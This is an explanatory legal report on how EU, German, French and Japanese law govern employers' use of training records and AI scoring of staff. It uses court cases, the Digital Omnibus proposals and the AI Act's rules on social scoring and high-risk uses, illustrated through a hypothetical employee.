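The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an organisation may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

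Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the rewrite. EDRi welcomed the rewrite's apparent removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise kept the prohibition and moved the point about contracts into a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. A June draft (Council of the EU, 2026) kept this recital and added that an organisation should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

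The recital would help Hanna's insurer a little, because her lawyer could no longer win just by pointing out that HR was able to read 14 applications. But the insurer would still have to show that the automated shortlist was necessary for the contract, and Hanna could still demand human intervention and contest the result.

A proposed change to access requests could matter more to employees. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. An employer might then be able to refuse an employee who wants to see a score in order to fight a dismissal. The Council's June draft instead focused on abusive intent, which the organisation would have to demonstrate. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute says the Commission's proposal weakens the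 data rights of all workers in the EU. The institute belongs to the trade-union movement, but the Uber cases support its concern, since the drivers used access requests to find out why they had lost their work.

None of this is law as of December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament's June draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,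 expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the two sides agree, employers have to follow the current Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers may have to wait for a national law before they can enforce these rules against a platform, because a directive normally can't impose duties on a private company by itself.

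Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also tell workers in advance which kinds of data its systems use and how much weight the main factors carry. For example, if a delivery platform gave fewer orders to couriers who hadn't finished its safety videos, the couriers should learn that finishing the videos affects how many orders they get.

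Platform workers have a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Unlike the Uber drivers, a courier therefore doesn't have to prove that a manager's review was symbolic. Hanna works for an insurer, not a platform, so she would still have to show that her amber label effectively determined the decision.

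## Works councils and unions against staff-rating software

Article 22 helps Hanna only after her insurer has rejected her, and she has to pursue the dispute herself. If she worked in Germany and her colleagues had elected a works council, the council could have used its right of co-determination to block the scoring before it began. If the council and the employer could not agree, an arbitration body with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair would have decided.

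### Why a training platform needs the council's agreement

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act covers technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply it to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A learning management system stores names beside quiz marks and completion dates, so it qualifies even if the training department only wants to send reminders.

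Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, interprets "monitoring device" broadly. In *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), it applied the term to a company's Facebook page because visitors could post comments there about how staff behaved and performed.

In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own accounts. The court's reason was that the employer couldn't see what anyone did in those accounts. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company licence that lets the employer count each person's logins. This may help explain why Accenture left 12 European countries out of its policy.

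Three other rights in the same act apply to training data. The table shows where each would have given a German works council a say at Hanna's insurer.

| Right | What the insurer could not have done alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring technology (section 87) | Introduce the LMS in January or add the team leader's dashboard in March |
| General appraisal principles (section 94) | Combine completions, quiz marks and logins into a score |
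| Selection guidelines (section 95) | Shortlist only people with a green score |
| How in-house training is carried out (section 98) | Decide whether modules end in a quiz and who sees the marks |

Since 2021 the act has made clear that the right over selection guidelines also applies when an employer uses AI to draw them up. The right over training doesn't cover brief instruction in a person's existing tasks, such as a ten-minute demonstration of a new claims form. But if the LMS records who watched the demonstration, section 87 still applies.

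A works council has no control over data protection as such. *EuGH*, by the law firm CMS, cites a December 2024 ruling by a Hesse court that section 87 doesn't cover data protection. A council can therefore negotiate over who sees quiz marks, since that is a question of monitoring, but it has no general veto over how the employer complies with the GDPR.

Employers complain that co-determination is slow, and for online software the complaint has some merit. Suppliers add features every few weeks, and a council may want to know what each one records before it agrees. An employer that needs a fire-safety course by next month may see no reason to negotiate over staff ratings that nobody has proposed. However, Hanna's insurer had no plan to rate people in January either, and negotiation would have forced someone to write down what the records were for.

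### An insurer's workload statistics

In April 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in a case about an insurer with claims handlers in 38 offices. The decision (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2017) describes software that would have recorded nearly everything the handlers did. For each person, it would have counted the letters and documents processed, those still waiting, and those that had waited more than two weeks, as well as new and closed claims, calls answered and calls made. It would also have recorded the length of calls, the time spent on follow-up work, the hours a handler was available, and how often the system logged someone off after a call rang unanswered.

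The insurer had a sensible reason for wanting these figures, because a group leader could see a handler's backlog but couldn't tell whether the handler was overloaded or slow. Handlers shared the incoming work, so someone who answered many calls also ended up dealing with post assigned to colleagues and could fall behind on their own.

Management and the works council failed to agree, and in 2012 an arbitration body approved the statistics with many safeguards. The software would compare each handler with the group's average and leave the report blank unless one of the main figures differed from the average by a set percentage, such as 20% for answered calls or 10% for the backlog. Only the handler and the group leader could open an individual report. Leaders would lose access to the one-week and four-week reports after 12 weeks, and the insurer had to delete all individual data within 400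 days. If a deviation showed up in the 26-week report, the leader had to discuss it with the handler and look for the cause together. Under the rules, a deviation did not in itself count against the handler. Two lower courts upheld the arrangement.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht overturned it. The judges accepted that an employer may want to find out who is overloaded and run its offices more efficiently. They also accepted, in the employer's favour, that a leader couldn't get the same long-term picture from the existing software. But they doubted that the statistics would serve the purpose, because the figures measured the quantity of work but not its difficulty or quality. A handler who closes few claims, for example, may have the difficult ones. At the hearing, neither side could explain how the numbers would reveal the causes of a difference.

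The extent of the monitoring decided the case. The software would have tracked the essential parts of each handler's job throughout the working day, with a new evaluation every week and no end date. The court thought this would put handlers under constant pressure not to stand out on any figure, for fear of a talk with the boss or something worse. Deleting old reports would not relieve that pressure because new ones would keep arriving, nor would restricting access, since the handler's direct superior would still have it.

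The handlers also couldn't tell when their leader was about to see their figures. Suppose a handler answers 90 calls a week and four colleagues answer 100 each. The handler is 8% below the group's average of 98, so the figure stays hidden. Two colleagues then leave, and their replacements answer 140 calls each. The average rises to 114, the handler is now 21% below it, and the leader sees a significant deviation even though the handler's work hasn't changed. The court objected to this dependence on the group. It also noted that the report would show a handler who was far below average on one figure and above it on the others, but never one who was moderately below average on everything.

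The German judges weighed the figures together, whereas France's Conseil d'État seems to have assessed Amazon's three warehouse indicators separately. The German judges left open the possibility of a more limited measure, such as a survey over a fixed period in offices whose productivity clearly differed from the norm.

A training platform wouldn't automatically fail the same test, since most employees spend only a few hours a month on it. If employees do most of their work through an AI assistant, an employer that logs every use of it is closer to the insurer's position. The works council's consent wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because German law requires the council as well as the employer to protect employees' personality rights. The court would have applied the same standard even if both sides had signed the agreement voluntarily.

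### €200 for a test of Workday

Another German case concerned an employer that broke an agreement. In 2017 a corporate group introduced Workday as its single HR system. Its German subsidiary still used SAP software, but copied employee data to the parent company's server in the United States so the group could test Workday.

The subsidiary and its works council had signed an agreement for the test phase. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the agreement banned using Workday for HR purposes such as appraisals during testing and listed the data the company could transfer, including names, starting dates, places of work and work contact details. The company also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status, and social-security and tax numbers.

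The employee who sued was the chair of the works council and had worked for the company or its predecessor since 1984, according to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's (2022) referral of the case to the EU court. His role made him well placed to notice the difference between the agreement and the transfer. He argued that the company could have tested the software with invented data.

The German judges asked whether a works agreement could itself make data processing lawful. Employers had some reason to think so, because a 1986 ruling, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, allowed works agreements to depart from German data-protection law even to employees' disadvantage.

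The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised that employers and works councils usually know the workplace well, but ruled that under the GDPR they may not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that undermine the protection of employees' data. Their agreements must meet the regulation's own requirements, including that the processing is necessary, and national courts must be able to check this in full. If Hanna's insurer got its works council to accept a redundancy ranking based on quiz marks in return for fewer dismissals, Piet could still ask a court whether using the marks was necessary.

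In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 of the €3,000 he had claimed. The law firm FGvW's *Employee's claim for damages due to employer's data protection violation* explains that the extra data wasn't necessary for the test, and that losing control over it counted as damage even without a financial loss. The employee had stopped objecting to the data on the agreed list, so the judges didn't examine whether the agreement itself complied with the GDPR.

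The €200 award was small for a case that had begun by 2019. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht, the claimant had to pay all the costs of the first trial and fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of the two appeals. Unless a union or an insurer covered these, he very probably spent more than he won. Such awards become a serious expense for an employer only if many people claim them; for 1,000 employees, they would total €200,000. Works councils have a more powerful remedy, because they can ask a labour court to stop an employer from using a system introduced without their agreement.

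### Zalando's peer ratings

Zalando, a Berlin-based online fashion retailer, had office staff rate one another in a system called Zonar. Zonar is a useful comparison because it combined development feedback with ratings that affected careers. The sociologists Staab and Geschke describe it in *Ratings als arbeitspolitisches Konfliktfeld* (2020), a revised version of their 2019 study. Employees named colleagues they had worked with closely, and their manager approved or changed the list. The colleagues gave up to five stars on each of several topics and wrote comments. The manager summarised the comments and added an assessment, and a committee sorted people into low, good and top performers. Employees told the researchers that these groups affected pay rises and promotion chances. A phone app also let colleagues rate each other at any time, though those ratings did not yet count.

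Staab and Geschke's *Digitale Beschäftigtenratings in der tertiären Arbeitswelt* (2020) reports that Zalando's management promoted ratings by coworkers as fairer and more reliable than the judgement of a single boss. The argument is serious, because averaging two supervisors' ratings predicts performance better than relying on one. But supervisors don't usually compete with the people they rate, whereas Zalando's staff might have been rating a rival for the next promotion or someone who would soon be rating them.

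The researchers found that Zonar increased control and competition and harmed the working atmosphere. They thought it failed to make people more productive but helped the company hold down wages. Interviewees spent one to three hours on each colleague's main review, and Zalando at the time recommended eight raters per person, so a single employee's review could take 8 to 24 hours of other people's work.

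Zalando's *Our Statement on the Hans Böckler Foundation Study* (2019) rejected these findings. It said the study relied on interviews with ten people, or 0.2% of the 5,000 eligible for Zonar. It also cited a recent staff survey in which 67% would recommend Zalando as an employer and only 13% wanted to work elsewhere within a year or two. Zalando said it had declined to take part because the study lacked neutrality from the start. The foundation that published the study is close to Germany's trade union federation, according to Reuters' *Zalando defends system of ranking staff like online products* (2019).

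The criticism of the sample is partly right. The researchers also held two group discussions, with five and eight employees, and they acknowledged that their results might not apply more widely. People who have been through the reviews can explain how the system works and what they dislike about it, but a sample this small can't show how common their complaints are. Zalando's survey doesn't show that either, because someone can recommend an employer and still resent its rating system.

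Zalando and the researchers also fought in court over whether works councils had been involved. Zalando had said that its councils co-determined Zonar, and it produced resolutions in which the council of its logistics company in Erfurt approved the system. In March 2020 a Hamburg appeal court barred the researchers from repeating that they had found no evidence of such involvement. But their study was about the Berlin offices. Staab and Geschke say that the parent company there had long had only a European-style works council with weaker rights, and that elections for a German one were planned for 2020. By their account, the Berlin staff who used Zonar most had no German works council of their own to negotiate over it and exercise the strongest rights in the Works Constitution Act.

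Berlin's data-protection authority (BlnBDI) investigated after the press reported on the study. The researchers had suspected that algorithms produced the ratings, but the authority's closing memo, *Abschlussvermerk zu „ZONAR“, dem 360-Grad Feedbacktool von Zalando* (2020), found no proof of this, since managers proposed the ratings and committees made the final decision. But the authority worried, much as the Federal Labour Court had in 2017, that people would feel constantly watched if any colleague might later rate them.

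In response, Zalando cut the recommended number of raters from eight to three. The authority also required a veto for cases where an employee and a manager couldn't agree on the raters. Zalando dropped the points scale, which it had found unhelpful, and its plan to store feedback over several review cycles. It now keeps only feedback from the latest cycle, although the final result can stay in the personnel file for as long as the person works there.

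Access to the feedback was harder to settle because Zalando feared that raters would be less honest if the person they rated could read everything. The authority decided that employees could see the feedback once the review was over, except for comments by their subordinates. It then considered the system lawful and noted that it had received no complaints. Zalando could therefore go on using peer reviews, with less data and fewer raters. The authority had to develop its own criteria because it knew of no comparable system. Other employers may need these criteria too, since BlnBDI (2021) observed in its annual report the following spring that more and more companies, especially young ones, were using this kind of feedback.

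### Consultation in France and disclosure in Japan

French employee representatives can delay new software but can't veto it. An employer must consult its elected staff committee before introducing new technology. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer may then go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

On 14 February 2025 a court in Nanterre enforced this against a company that had begun using several AI tools before the consultation ended. The company called it a pilot, but the judge found that staff were already working with the tools, at least to some extent, so the company had started to implement its project. It had to suspend the tools until the committee had finished the consultation. Judges in Créteil and Paris also sided with staff representatives later that year. The Paris case was about AI tools at the public broadcaster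 France Télévisions.

Employers can fairly object that they can't explain a tool to a committee before anyone has tried it. The Nanterre decision allows a limited experiment to prepare a proposal, but a rollout to whole departments goes beyond that. Pilots often start with a training course and a count of who logs in afterwards, so if the committee hears about the tool only after the pilot, the employer may already have months of records on named people. The AI Act separately requires employers to inform workers about some systems, but the French rule doesn't depend on how risky a tool is.

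In Japan, the union JMITU obtained information about an AI tool that IBM Japan was already using to advise managers on pay rises. IBM introduced the tool in 2019. When the union asked what data it considered, the company at first refused to say, arguing that the tool's output was for managers and not for staff. In April 2020 the union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission that IBM was not bargaining in good faith.

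The union and IBM Japan settled in August 2024, after more than four years. The company agreed to disclose the 40 items that the tool took into account and to explain how they related to its pay criteria. It had named skills as one of the broad factors, so the list could help the union find out whether course records played a part. The settlement didn't ban the tool. A list of inputs also doesn't show how much each one counts, so Hanna could learn from such a list that her login days affected her score, but not that they made up 30% of it.

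### Clauses that keep training data out of appraisals

German works agreements on learning platforms commonly ban employers from using the records to monitor performance or behaviour. Stricter ones also limit what managers can see. An employee might see their own marks, attempts and wrong answers, while their manager sees only whether they have finished a compulsory course. The employer can still check that a forklift driver has a valid certificate.

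Some agreements allow only what they list. The Workday agreement listed the data fields that the company could transfer, and the insurer's workload agreement listed the only reports that managers could run. A list of reports would have helped Hanna most. If her council had approved only one report, a list of unfinished modules for the trainers, both the team leader's dashboard and the amber label would have needed a new agreement. A general promise not to monitor performance is easier to get around, because HR could claim that the score measured engagement.

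There is little evidence on how well employers follow such clauses. Court cases cover only the breaches that someone noticed and took to court. In the Workday case, the company exceeded a precise list it had signed, though no court found that it used the data to appraise anyone.

Works agreements also cannot stop a judge from considering evidence, as the Federal Labour Court held in June 2023. A foundry had accused a worker of leaving before a shift and still claiming pay for it, and relied on video from the factory gate. The worker pointed to a works agreement that restricted the use of attendance data. Courts exclude evidence only for stronger reasons, such as a serious violation of the employee's fundamental rights.

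If the insurer dismissed Piet and produced his quiz marks in court, he therefore couldn't rely on the agreement alone to have them excluded. He could still argue that the marks are very weak evidence of how he handles claims, and the council could go to court to stop the insurer from evaluating marks in this way again. But neither step would protect him nearly as well as keeping the marks from his manager in the first place.

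Deleting data is more reliable than promising not to use it. If an LMS erases wrong answers once someone passes, HR can't look them up two years later. Where the employer needs to keep individual records, an agreement can require the software to log who opens them and let the council inspect the log. At Hanna's insurer, the log might show that someone in HR opened her record an hour before drawing up the shortlist, but not whether the record changed that person's mind.

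## Social scoring and high-risk uses under the EU AI Act

A German works council can negotiate over any software that records what employees do, even a plain list of course completions. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers only AI systems, but it applies in every member state whether or not employees have elected a council. It bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring. It allows others, classed as "high-risk", subject to duties such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and some on the deployer, which uses it. With training software, the provider is usually the supplier and the deployer is the employer.

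The Act may not cover Hanna's score at all. Like the Illinois law, it defines AI as systems that infer how to generate their outputs, whereas her insurer's software only applies fixed weights. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the definition. But the draft also discusses an "AI-enabled" calculator that averages students' grades, so the boundary isn't clear. The Act would cover the score if the insurer replaced its formula with a model that learned its weights from the records of people it had promoted. Suppose it does this.

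### The ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025, in companies as well as in government. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the conditions for the ban to apply. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The ban concerns AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label, so both Hanna's 73.1 and her amber label would qualify. The Commission reads the time requirement as excluding a one-off rating from a single setting. One quiz mark would therefore probably not meet this requirement, but four weeks of logins and completions could.

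The Commission interprets "social behaviour" broadly, including behaviour in business settings such as paying debts. Its list of personal characteristics includes interests, reliability and performance at work. Training records would easily fit these categories.

The score must also lead to worse treatment, or be capable of doing so. If a manager combines the score with other facts, the ban can still apply as long as the score plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. As in the SCHUFA ruling, it makes no difference if one company calculates the score and another acts on it. Rewards can count too, because an employer that favours some people treats the others less favourably.

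These conditions alone would cover a good deal of ordinary staff management. Most of it remains legal because the ban applies only if the treatment also takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

The Commission gives examples of social scoring that the AI Act prohibits. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of benefit fraud from irrelevant facts such as a claimant's performance at work, and an insurance company may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to price life insurance. A municipality may not withdraw benefits from residents because an AI system rates them as untrustworthy for lapses such as returning library books late.

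By contrast, a car insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. By the same reasoning, Amazon's delivery contractors could use driving data to assess their drivers' driving, but dismissing a driver because a phone kept sliding off the seat would be much harder to justify.

The Act's introductory text also protects lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and the Commission lists "specific employee evaluations" among the practices that the Act doesn't ban as such. If an authority investigates, the supplier and the employer still have to show that the data is relevant, that they collected it lawfully and that the treatment is proportionate. This should be easier for a test designed for one post than for a general rating of an employee's worth. A breach of the ban can cost a large company up to €35 million or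 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act separately bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A course that used the webcam to detect whether an employee was bored would break this ban, even if nobody used the result in a decision. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that infers frustration from the wording of survey answers probably falls outside the ban. Headset assessments that analyse people's movements could come close to it. Inferring from those movements that a candidate is nervous would be emotion recognition, but measuring how quickly the candidate notices rubbish on a shelf would not.

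### When training software becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4(b) covers AI intended for decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

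The European Commission published its draft guidelines on these uses on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version won't be binding either, but the authorities that supervise the Act will probably use it as their starting point.

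In one example in the draft, a company uses AI to analyse employees' quiz results and course completions in voluntary modules, and the system gives feedback and suggestions only to the employee. The European Commission doesn't consider this high-risk, because the system measures learning and plays no part in appraisals, promotions or managers' decisions.

Under the draft, AI that evaluates people's performance in training falls under point 4(b) when the evaluation feeds into appraisals, continued employment or eligibility for a higher grade. The same quizzes, answers and software can therefore be classified differently depending on how the results are used. The draft also describes a law firm whose AI allocates client work partly by a score that includes lawyers' voluntary participation in training. This is high-risk because the work people get affects their careers. Assigning forklift work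 only to people with a forklift permit is not high-risk, since the system checks a formal requirement rather than evaluating behaviour.

Whether a use is on the high-risk list doesn't depend on whether a person makes the final decision. The Commission includes cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output, and it treats failing to promote someone as a decision. This test is wider than those in Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules for 2027, which don't apply when a person genuinely makes the decision.

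The Commission also reads the monitoring category broadly. The Act refers to AI that monitors "and" evaluates employees, but the draft treats either one as enough. On this reading, AI that systematically tracked how much each employee used a new tool could be high-risk even if nobody rated the employees. Employers can fairly object that this departs from the Act's wording, and a court may have to settle the question.

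An exception covers AI that an employer uses only to meet a legal obligation, for safety, or to protect company property. Software that tracks compulsory fire-safety training for a regulator would probably qualify. An AI-generated phishing risk score might qualify too if only the security team sees it. But the Commission gives employee risk profiling as an example of evaluating behaviour. The exception would no longer apply if HR used the score for warnings or bonuses.

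Training departments may find the draft too strict about feedback. It treats AI that supports employees in their tasks as not high-risk if it alerts only the worker, and not "any other person within the employer organisation". A company trainer is such a person, so AI that alerts the trainer when Hanna is stuck on a module might not meet this condition. In education, the draft normally treats learning analytics that give teachers insights into students' progress as not high-risk. A stricter rule for companies makes some sense because what a trainer knows may reach a manager, but it could also discourage the help that Hanna's insurer promised in January.

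### When the employer becomes the provider

Suppose an insurer buys an AI tutor designed for private feedback, and HR later uses everyone's results to make a shortlist. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The insurer would have to document how the tutor works, test its accuracy and check that it meets the Act's requirements, even though it didn't write the software and may not know how the tutor evaluates an answer.

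The original supplier must normally cooperate and provide the information the new provider needs. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. The employer could then have to fulfil all of a provider's duties with few of the documents it needs.

The European Commission warns that a supplier can't just exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. For example, if an authority read Microsoft's marketing of People Skills for "talent management" as covering employee promotions, Microsoft could be the provider of a high-risk system despite its disclaimer.

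Article 25 is easiest to apply when someone has openly decided on the new use, as HR did with the shortlist. It is less clear how it applies if one team leader looks at the tutor's results before writing an appraisal and tells nobody. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the insurer could argue that the team leader had misused the tutor without changing its purpose. That argument would be hard to believe if every team leader did the same and HR knew. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. An employer that has promised private feedback can avoid the problem by giving managers no access to the results.

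### Why profiling rules out an exemption

Article 6(3) exempts some AI systems whose use is on the high-risk list. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. In the draft's example of preparatory work, a manufacturer's AI collects attendance records and sends managers a monthly report without scores, flags or recommendations. A similar report on unfinished modules could qualify, so the dashboard that Hanna's team leader got in March might be exempt if it only displayed her records.

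However, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, as the software behind Hanna's score does. Her employer therefore can't claim the exemption by arguing that the score is only preparation for a human decision. Splitting the work between two products, one that summarises quiz results and another that ranks the candidates, wouldn't help either, because the European Commission would assess them as a single system.

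The profiling rule treats a score that barely affects a decision the same as one that determines it. But it saves employees and authorities from having to establish how much a panel relied on a score, as the judge did in the Houston case.

Employers would be unwise to rely on the grade calculator example in the Commission's draft. The calculator turns a student's marks into a weighted average for the teacher, and the Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task, although it also seems to evaluate a person automatically. The exemption is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft, where the Commission treats giving data a score or ranking as more than a narrow procedural task.

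### Workplace training as education

Point 3 of Annex III covers AI used in education and vocational training to decide who gets into a course, evaluate what people have learned, assess which level of education suits them or watch for cheating in tests. The draft interprets "educational and vocational training institutions" broadly, including private and online institutions, adult education and courses outside the formal school system.

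Having an LMS probably does not make Hanna's insurer such an institution, since the Commission says that educational institutions normally have accreditation or approval from the authorities. A large company's academy might be one if it awards recognised certificates, and an outside training college very probably is. The draft also treats AI that matches employees with suitable vocational programmes as high-risk. An employer that uses such a system to allocate places at a training college could therefore be using high-risk AI before any employee's learning is assessed.

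For tests, the draft distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives people feedback while they learn. Only AI for summative evaluation is high-risk. If a college uses AI to mark the final exam for a trade certificate, the system is high-risk even if no employer sees the mark. An AI tutor that sets practice questions for the exam is not high-risk, provided the results don't count towards the final grade.

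Point 3 of Annex III protects a person's route to a qualification, and point 4 protects their job. A practice quiz that is not high-risk under the education rules can therefore become high-risk under point 4 when an employer's HR team puts the results in a promotion file.

### Four uses of the same training records

The table shows how the Act would probably classify four ways in which Hanna's insurer could use AI to analyse training records.

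| What the AI system does | Banned as social scoring? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives employees private feedback on voluntary courses | No | No |
| Includes course completions in a promotion score | Very probably not | Yes |
| Ranks employees by logins for redundancy selection | Probably not, but open to challenge | Yes, unless banned |
| Combines training, well-being and social-media data in a promotion score | Very probably | The ban takes precedence |

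An AI tutor analyses Hanna's quizzes and privately suggests a module on fraud. Nobody treats her worse as a result, so this isn't social scoring. The tutor has no role in decisions about her work and she isn't studying for a qualification, so neither point 4(b) nor point 3 applies. Making the training compulsory would probably not change this as long as only she saw the results. But if she had to pass the tutor's quizzes to keep her job, the tutor would be high-risk.

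The insurer's promotion score uses completions, quiz marks and logins to predict who will do well in a senior post. It is high-risk because of its purpose, and the exemption doesn't apply because it involves profiling. It also meets some of the conditions for social scoring, because the insurer rates people's behaviour over time and treats low scorers less favourably. However, training for a job and promotion in that job belong to the same context, and missing one promotion isn't obviously disproportionate. The insurer's problem with purpose limitation under the GDPR wouldn't by itself make the score social scoring.

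A redundancy ranking is closer to the ban. If the insurer used an AI system in its redundancy round to rank claims handlers by their use of an optional AI assistant, that would be at least high-risk, because redundancy counts as termination under the draft. Logins to a work tool aren't from an unrelated context, but an employee could argue that the treatment is disproportionate. Using an optional tool less than one's colleagues is minor compared with losing a job, and the logins may have nothing to do with how well someone handles claims.

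The insurer's need to choose somebody doesn't justify choosing people by their logins, even if redundancy isn't a punishment. If the insurer has good evidence that skill with the assistant matters in the remaining jobs, and that the ranking measures this skill, an authority would probably treat the system as high-risk rather than banned. Without such evidence, the insurer would struggle to show that the dismissals were justified. If someone in HR simply sorted a spreadsheet by login count, the AI Act wouldn't apply, although the same six people might lose their jobs.

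A score is much harder to defend if it uses data from employees' private lives. Suppose a supplier sells a "commitment index" for deciding which claims handlers to promote, and the index combines course records with stress levels from a well-being app and the tone of people's social-media posts. The posts have no apparent connection with handling claims. The European Commission gives a similar example of a banned practice, in which a government rates citizens and their social-media activity affects their job opportunities.

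The insurer might argue that the well-being data comes from work because it pays for the app. But employees use the app to look after their health and wouldn't expect their answers to affect a promotion. If the app infers stress from someone's face or voice, the ban on emotion recognition could also apply.

Even a small weight on social-media data can change an employee's label. Hanna's score is 82.5 when quizzes count for more than logins. Suppose that score makes up 90% of the new index, social-media data makes up the other 10%, and the software gives zero to anyone without an account. Hanna has no account, so she drops to 74.25 and gets an amber label. The guidelines don't give a minimum weight below which unrelated data stops mattering. Social-media data can be relevant to some jobs, though. An employer choosing a spokesperson could reasonably look at how candidates write in public.

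Employers in China have reportedly ranked staff by their points in Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app that the Communist Party's propaganda department launched in 2019. Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes, many of them about the party and its leader, Xi Jinping. In April 2019, The New York Times reported that many employers required staff to submit daily screenshots of their points. Some private companies ranked employees by their use of the app and named the best "star learners", while government offices made people who fell behind write self-criticisms. The report describes the practices of particular employers, so it doesn't show how common the rankings were or whether they affected promotions.

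An AI ranking based on political study would very probably break the EU ban on social scoring if it influenced promotions or led to punishment, because political study has no connection with most jobs. Even a prize for the top users could be a problem, since it favours them over their colleagues. However, the app seems to award points by fixed rules, and an employer that only sorts the totals may not be using an AI system. In that case, the GDPR would be more useful to an employee than the AI Act, because it gives extra protection to data revealing political opinions. The points were also easy to inflate, since programmers published scripts that collected them automatically, much as some Amazon employees used AI agents to run up their token counts.

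### What the Act requires from December 2027

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. For employment systems, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside inspection, then registers the system in an EU database.

An employer that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Any data the employer supplies must be relevant to the system's purpose. At Hanna's insurer, the relevance requirement would give someone a reason to ask why a promotion model uses login days without adjusting them for part-time work.

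An employer must inform affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act doesn't require the employer to negotiate with them, but member states may give workers stronger rights, so German co-determination still applies. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A European school district that wanted to use AI to score teachers as Houston did would have to do this assessment, but a private insurer that scored employees for promotion wouldn't.

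Article 86 gives employees a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the employee believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so Hanna could use this right even if an HR manager had read all 14 applications and used the AI score as one important consideration. An employee can also complain to the supervising authority, which can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching its duties as a provider or deployer.

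The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The postponement doesn't affect the bans on social scoring and emotion recognition, so a supplier still can't sell a commitment index that breaks them during the delay.

The duties apply to a high-risk system already in use before the cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date, but the cut-off probably moved to December 2027 along with the duties. A private employer that installed a promotion model in 2025 and made no significant design changes could therefore keep using it indefinitely without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

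This exception spares employers from replacing everything at once. But it gives them a reason to keep an old model that predicts badly, because a thorough redesign would bring it under the Act. The supplier of online training software may change the design anyway, though it's unclear how large an update must be to count as significant.

### Criticism and plans for a wider law

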